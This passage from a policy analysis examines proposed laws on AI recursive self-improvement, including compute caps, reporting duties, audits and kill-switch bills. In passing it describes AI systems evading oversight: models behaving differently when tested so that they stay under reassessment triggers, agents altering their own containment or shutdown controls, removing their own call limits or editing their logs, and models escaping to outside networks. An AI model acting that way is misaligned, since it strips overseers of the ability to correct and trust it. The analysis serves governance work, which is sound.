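The jobs that clearly count total 20%, which is under the cap, but including all the disputed jobs raises the total to 31% and puts the developer in breach.

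A regulator could sort the disputed jobs by purpose, but most cases would then depend on the company's own labels. It could sort them by whether the work ended up in a stronger model, but that may not be known until months after the report was due. It might work better to presume that any job counts if it involved a frontier model's weights or training code, unless the company could show that the job served safety. The coding assistant would then count if an engineer used it on the training code, but not if they used it on the billing system.

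Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the records that this would need:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, the kind of work, the user, the type of chip, the model and the data. One sample entry ties a research job of 96,000 chip-hours to an employee and a training script.
2. A weighting converts different chips into a common unit.
3. The company sorts the jobs into work that advances capabilities and everything else.
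4. An independent auditor checks the result, and the company publishes the totals.

The accompanying blog post, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives an example in which capabilities research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The post's headline totals for capabilities are slightly higher, at 66% and 20%, apparently because they include customer traffic that the company later trains on. Counting that traffic toward capabilities would settle one of the disputed rows above.

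Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error around 6%. In the invented example, disagreement over categories makes a bigger difference than 6%.

SB 27 also leaves room for manipulation because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses 20% of its chips for research, running them at 40% of their top speed, and the other 80% for customers, running them at 10%. Research accounts for 20% of the total if the company measures what its chips could do, but 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.08), or 50%, if it measures the operations they perform. Both methods are defensible, and a company near the cap would naturally prefer the first.

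A 25% cap also allows a developer twice as much research if it doubles its computing power. Mowshowitz thinks the bill may also allow absolute limits on capability advancement, which would close that gap if the state used them.

No independent party would have to verify the reports until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins, and Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. A waiting period needs the same records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same is true of a ban, unless the government shuts the chips off.

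### The four cases under the proposals

| | Khanna's bill | SB 27 | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, hospital software | Outside, unless "self-improve" includes retraining a narrow model | Outside | Outside |
| Case B, coding agent | Arguably banned if it changes its own containment or shutdown controls | Outside | Outside |
| Case C, model building its successor | Banned until the agency approves, if the model acts "on its own" | Allowed after the waiting period and within the cap | Outside until a successor is superintelligent |
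| Case D, small firm | Banned on paper | Outside | Outside |

SB 27 deals with Case C most directly, but the developer could avoid it by using the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think that a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform an older, larger one that has completed a waiting period of several months. The developer could then use the smaller model for the research while the larger one waited. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. This seems right, because the bill was designed to overcome a weakness that all compute thresholds share, and the exemption reintroduces it.

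Case B points to another gap. A startup can use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and the work doesn't count towards the developer's cap. The startup could then sell its findings to the developer. A rule against buying such research would be hard to write without also preventing the developer from hiring the startup's staff or reading its papers.

### The argument for a ban

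In his September statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wanted more investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, and opposed any law that shielded AI companies from liability. The statement doesn't say who would decide that the research was finished. The reasoning behind this demand and the bills runs roughly as follows:

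1. AI systems may soon be able to design and train better successors with little human help.
2. Successors made this way could become too capable for people to control, with catastrophic results.
3. Competition prevents developers from holding back enough on their own.
4. A law could stop or slow the work at an acceptable cost.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit it until somebody has shown how to do it safely.

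The claim about competition has the best support, and much of it comes from inside the industry. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies mostly skip basic safety practices because they fear falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Anthropic's decision to delay a training run shows that a company can hold back, but only by weeks.

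### Whether the danger is speculative

No AI system has yet gone through a runaway loop of self-improvement, and Google reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research overall. Opponents can fairly argue that a ban would be sure to do harm, for example by slowing medical and scientific progress, to prevent something that may never happen.

Supporters answer partly with forecasts. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, but stressed the uncertainty (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, and colleagues there expect it later that year. These forecasts come from people campaigning for legislation and are hard to check in advance.

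Recent failures of control are firmer evidence. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News. These incidents show that a leading developer can't reliably contain its current models. That makes it harder to assume that somebody would stop a self-improving model in time, though it doesn't show that such a model would be catastrophic.

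Mowshowitz gives the more interesting reply, which accepts the uncertainty. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, fearing that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Because self-improvement may now be less than a year away, Mowshowitz sees a badly run slowdown as the smaller risk. This is a good argument for limits that officials can loosen if the danger recedes. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, because a mistaken ban would keep doing harm after everyone had recognised the mistake.

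Larsen and Dean, who support a cap, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

### Whether developers could get around it

Loopholes in SB 27 could let a developer stay within the letter of the law by using a smaller model, hiring a startup or choosing a convenient unit. Developers could avoid the $1 billion test in similar ways, because it counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A simple ban would have fewer numbers to exploit, but its effect would depend entirely on one phrase, such as "on their own".

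Supporters reply that the legislature can still amend the bill, and that an imperfect limit is better than none. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs both SB 27 and AB 1, a companion bill on safety assessments, for this reason. The reply works if companies can avoid the cap only by using noticeably weaker models, because the law would still slow them down. If the smaller models are just as good, the law would mostly add paperwork.

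These bills restrict only the largest developers, which doesn't fit another suspicion, that strict rules protect big companies from competition. Mowshowitz observes that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

### Whether one state or country can act alone

Bonta argues that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and does not expect Congress to act soon. The industry's presence gives the state some leverage, since companies would find it harder to move thousands of researchers than to rent servers in Texas. Courts would probably have to decide how far a California cap could govern computers in other states.

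Congress could also overrule the state. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could include SB 27. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues describe Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, released in November, as a federal floor, which normally means that states may go further. The bill also adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

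A harder objection is that Chinese companies could catch up while American ones are limited. Lifland and colleagues reply that the limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That is true, but the effect would shrink as Chinese developers relied more on their own research, and Zhipu already wants its next model to train itself. A short American delay might reduce the lead only slightly, but a long one without an agreement would let others decide whether to build self-improving systems. Khanna's bill therefore calls on the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls.

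### Whether a ban would stop safety research

Safety researchers train, alter and test models, and AI can help them do it faster. A strict ban would prevent a model from designing a more capable successor, but it could also prevent it from designing one that was easier to control.

SB 27 is meant to avoid this by allowing a new model to do safety and security work during the waiting period and letting the state require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. But safety and capability research overlap. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to classify the work as safety research. Khanna's bill would leave such cases to the agency, which could approve individual projects but would first have to be set up.

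According to Newsweek, a Microsoft white paper takes a middle course, calling for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement. Such safeguards might let a model run safety experiments freely but require permission before it trains a successor.

A supporter of a full ban could answer that AI-led safety research is only as reliable as people's ability to check it. If staff can no longer tell whether the model in Case C has improved its successor as it claims, they can't tell whether it has made the successor safe either. This argument is persuasive when a model chooses and judges its own experiments, but much weaker when it runs experiments that people have designed and can repeat. Banning both would stop useful safety work while adding little protection.

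## Proposals to widen reporting, assessment and inspection

The bans and caps proposed in Congress and California would restrict self-improvement. Other proposals would leave it legal but require developers to report it, reassess models as those models change, or admit outside inspectors. A cap would also need some of these measures, because a government can't enforce a limit on research without knowing what research is being done.

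### Duties that depend on what a system does

Kwon and Casper describe options for closing the gaps they identified in scope, timing and information, but do not recommend any of them. One option is to base duties on a system's function, whether or not the developer has released it. These duties might begin when a company relies on a system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards.

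The model in Case C, which builds its successor inside a large developer, would meet at least the first two conditions. The self-rewriting coding agent in Case B and the small firm's agent in Case D, which existing rules barely cover, might also meet them. But an ordinary coding assistant with access to a company's servers would qualify too, so thousands of businesses would have to complete paperwork for one. Limiting the rule to large developers would remove most of that paperwork, but it would also exclude Cases B and D.

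A company could also understate how much it relies on a model, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise. Permissions are easier to check, because an auditor can see in the access settings whether a model can start a training run without approval. New York's office for frontier AI could probably adopt a permissions test without a new statute, by using it to define "extensive" internal use.

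Kwon and Casper propose counting the computing power spent on running a model instead. Each token that a model reads or writes takes about 2 × P operations, where P is the number of parameters in use. With 500 billion parameters, that is about 10^12 operations a token. If the research agents in Case C process 100 billion tokens a day, they use about 10^23 operations a day and would reach a threshold of 10^25 after about 100 days, even if the company used the model only internally.

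This would also count the work of the agent in Case B, whose changes to its own scaffolding add nothing to training compute. It would do little about Case D, because a firm with eight H100 chips would need about 80 years to reach 10^25. A threshold low enough to include that firm would also include many harmless chatbots.

A developer could delay the trigger by switching to a model a tenth of the size, or by treating each fine-tuned version as a new model, so the rule would have to combine the totals for all models doing the same job. A regulator could check the reported total against a data centre's chips and running time, which makes this test easier to verify than one based on function. But it is a less accurate measure of danger, because a research agent might make its most important discovery in the first week.

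Another advantage of a threshold, according to Kwon and Casper, is that it limits how long a valuable model can run before security duties apply. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Acharya and Delaney argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to protect internal models from sophisticated attackers. If they are right, this limit would be useful.

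### Reassessment after an event

For models that change gradually, Kwon and Casper suggest requiring a new assessment after particular events, not only on fixed dates. In Case C, these events might be a benchmark score 10% above that of the last fully assessed version, the first permission to start training runs, or an attempt to get around a control. The second would trigger an assessment after a dangerous change that did not affect the score.

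IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a simpler trigger. A developer would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the report would argue that this use is safe. The report can generally cover just the most capable or riskiest model, which limits the work involved. But the developer still decides what counts as "substantially" more capable or riskier.

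The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan U.S. House bill on frontier models, would take part of that decision away from the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Under the July text, they would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess their safeguards, including those for internal use, at least every six months. If new abilities or material changes to a model invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this to the department and the developer.

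In the example of 60 small updates, each of which the developer considered immaterial, the verifier could reach a different conclusion. This improves on the state laws, but it works only if the verifier sees the updates. The bill gives the verifier access on request, not automatically.

The department would write the criteria for a "substantial modification", whereas California and New York leave them to each company. But the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and "deploy" again means making it available to a third party. Daily fine-tuning of an internal model would apparently not count, so the verifier's separate duty to report material changes matters more.

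The developer chooses and hires its own verifier, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing. To address this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and lets the department revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits, which removes another incentive to be careful.

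Event triggers are also vulnerable to gaming. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train models to pass the tests. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, keeping its score below the trigger even if the company is honest.

### Records of modifications

A duty to keep auditable records would make it easier to reconstruct how a system had changed. Each entry could give the time of the change, the part affected, who or what proposed and approved it, and any test results. An auditor could then compare any two versions, however small the steps between them.

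A logging duty would be most useful in Case B, where the high-risk rules don't require the vendor to log the agent's edits. A log would show when the agent built the tool that scores job applicants. In Case A, the hospital software's records would show which version read a particular patient's scan. The firm in Case D could keep a log cheaply, but the log wouldn't help a regulator that didn't know the firm existed.

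The system must not be able to alter its own log. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit a log stored beside it, just as the programs in Zelikman and colleagues' experiment removed their own call limits. Storing the log on a separate system, where the agent can add entries but not delete them, would prevent most of this tampering. A company could still run a second, unlogged copy of the model, so an auditor would have to check whether the company was using more computing power than the logged activity required.

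*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further and proposes that incident reports and performance data flow continuously to regulators in machine-readable form. Schrepel models this on the EU's Digital Services Act, which provides for similar monitoring of very large online platforms. In Case C, the regulator might see a jump in ability within days. But it would also receive far more data than its staff could read, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents.

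### Fuller reports, and earlier ones

Kwon and Casper suggest that California and New York receive the underlying test data and methods as well as summaries. They also suggest a minimum standard for an adequate assessment and a procedure for escalating worrying results. With the test data, an official could have seen, for instance, that an acceleration factor described as "not yet" two was 1.97 on one indicator. The burden would fall mostly on the state, which would need secure storage and people able to interpret the data.

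Earlier reports might help as much as fuller ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that companies write a "system card", a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before they use the model internally, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. In Case C, the successor could start on a third model before the next state summary was due. With a system card, the agencies would know about the successor before it started work.

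A developer could blur the starting date by calling early use "testing", because staff often test and use the same unfinished model. Stix and colleagues also address their recommendations to companies, so nobody would enforce them. They suggest that governments offer access to energy and better security in return for the information. The offer might attract a large developer that is short of electricity, but it would appeal less to one with something alarming to hide.

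### Measures of research automation

Governments could also require figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and identifies four as promising for confidential reporting to governments.

| Measure | What a rise could indicate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | AI is replacing researchers | A bigger training run has the same effect |
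| Division of computing power among research activities | Models are doing more of the research | The company decides how to label each job |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, from staff surveys | Staff are handing over important choices | Staff who approve a model's plan may count the decision as their own |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Models need closer oversight | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer |

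If a laboratory spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, computing makes up 80% of the total. If computing spending rises to $9 billion the next year and staff spending stays the same, the share reaches 90%, whether the extra money went to running AI systems that do research or to one large training run. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure is reliable and recommend reading several together. If AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects in its work both rose at the same time, that would be a much clearer warning than either increase alone.

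Another suggestion is that governments might collect industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but hide which company had automated the most, so officials couldn't use the totals to decide which companies to examine.

Another measure in the paper is a list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. It may suit regulators better than some of the four, and Chan and colleagues consider it a feasible starting point for companies. The list would show whether the model in Case C could start a training run by itself, while revealing little about the company's methods. None of the measures helps with the other three cases, because the measures describe research inside AI developers.

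*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that nobody has said what value of these figures would indicate too much automation. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish similar data, but neither has named a level at which it would limit its research. A reporting duty without such a level could still reveal a trend, but a company could report 26% one year and 70% the next and remain compliant.

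### Auditors who question the staff

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test directly whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would work inside the company.

1. They follow the research and select a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method. It may include the work of hundreds of AI agents.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Between them they must know the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and be familiar with the findings. They need not explain the model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can.
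3. If they fail, work on the contribution stops until they have put the problem right, as does any release that depends on it. The team can appeal.
4. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything, and it must withdraw affected releases.

The proposal addresses a weakness of rules that require human approval. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each change can approve 400 a day, but couldn't pass this examination on them. The problem already exists to some degree. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

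Auditors need to check only a sample of contributions. If staff don't understand 10% of them, auditing 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one that they don't understand. If the share is 1%, the chance drops to 18%. The method can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but it is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage by a model.

Staff could prepare by memorising an explanation the model wrote for them, so auditors would have to ask questions the explanation doesn't cover. Few people outside the companies could ask such questions well. Bodkin and colleagues want developers to adopt the audits voluntarily, and no law requires them. However, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have access to staff and systems and could ask similar questions.

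### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would create the strongest inspection power of any of these proposals. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the programme could demand code, training data and model weights.

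The bill's ban on deployment by noncompliant developers covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", but the bill also fines anyone who breaches the ban or the duty to cooperate at least $1 million a day. A developer that refused to hand over the weights of a purely internal model, such as the one in Case C, could owe $365 million after a year. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they conclude from the ban's limited scope that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on such systems. However, the developer could dispute whether internal research counts as use in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the department would first have to know which developers to ask.

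In other respects the bill covers more than the state laws. It applies as soon as a company takes steps to start a training run, so it would cover the successor in Case C from its first day, whereas California's law is unclear on this. A "developer" includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, so the firm in Case D could be one if the model it downloaded took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the firm then violated the bill, the minimum fine of $1 million a day would probably bankrupt it.

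A company could avoid the bill by training its model with just under 10^26 operations, and the department could change the definition that sets this threshold only with Congress's approval. The programme would also gather the weights of the most powerful American models in one department, which would have to protect them from theft. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

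Kwon and Casper list other penalties that a law on internal models could use, including fines scaled to revenue, bans on releases, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model. A company that sells nothing would pay very little in fines and wouldn't be hurt by a ban, but personal liability would affect it as much as any other company. All of these penalties depend on somebody noticing the breach, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

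### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another federal bill on 23 July 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive AI systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include a system altering its own safety restrictions without authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident and inspect the site to check that the company had obeyed. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

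The bill covers companies that sell access to such a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A very successful vendor in Case B could qualify. The developer in Case C might also qualify if it sold a large chatbot, because the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology" of the company and isn't clearly limited to the one it sells. The bill would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing. Its list of shutdown powers also doesn't include stopping a training run.

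By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the federal bans, these bills lapse when the current Congress ends.

### Nuclear inspectors and drug trials

If the developer in Case C had an on-site inspector with the live data access that inspectors have at American nuclear plants, the inspector would see the successor's training run begin and would not have to wait for a quarterly summary.

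The comparison with nuclear inspection fails in several ways. A nuclear plant needs a licence before anyone builds it and is hard to hide, so the regulator knows where to send inspectors, whereas a model can run in any large data centre. Nuclear inspectors can also compare readings such as temperature and pressure with known safe limits, but nobody knows the benchmark score at which a model becomes dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nuclear operators prove they understand a system whose principles are well known, while even a model's designers can't fully explain its behaviour.

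Drug regulation offers a better model for timing. An American company must file its plans with the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and it normally waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. A similar rule would require the developer in Case C to file its tests and safeguards before the older model started research. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is similar, but no outside authority conducts a review or can stop the company from going ahead.

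But unlike a drug, a model that staff fine-tune daily would change during those 30 days, so the filing would have to describe a range of permitted changes, as the FDA's change control plans do for medical software. Drug companies also have a strong reason to cooperate because they need the FDA's approval to sell anything, whereas a developer can benefit from an internal model without selling it. The rule for drugs takes effect when a person first receives one, because a compound in a laboratory flask does nothing by itself, but the model in Case C could do harm while it was still in the laboratory.

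Stix and colleagues reviewed seven dangerous industries, including nuclear research and drugs, but focused on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The American rules on dangerous pathogens fit Case C particularly well, because a laboratory must register before it possesses a listed organism, even if it sells nothing. However, officials can list pathogens by name, whereas they would have to test each new AI model, and retest it as it changed, to know whether it belonged on such a list.
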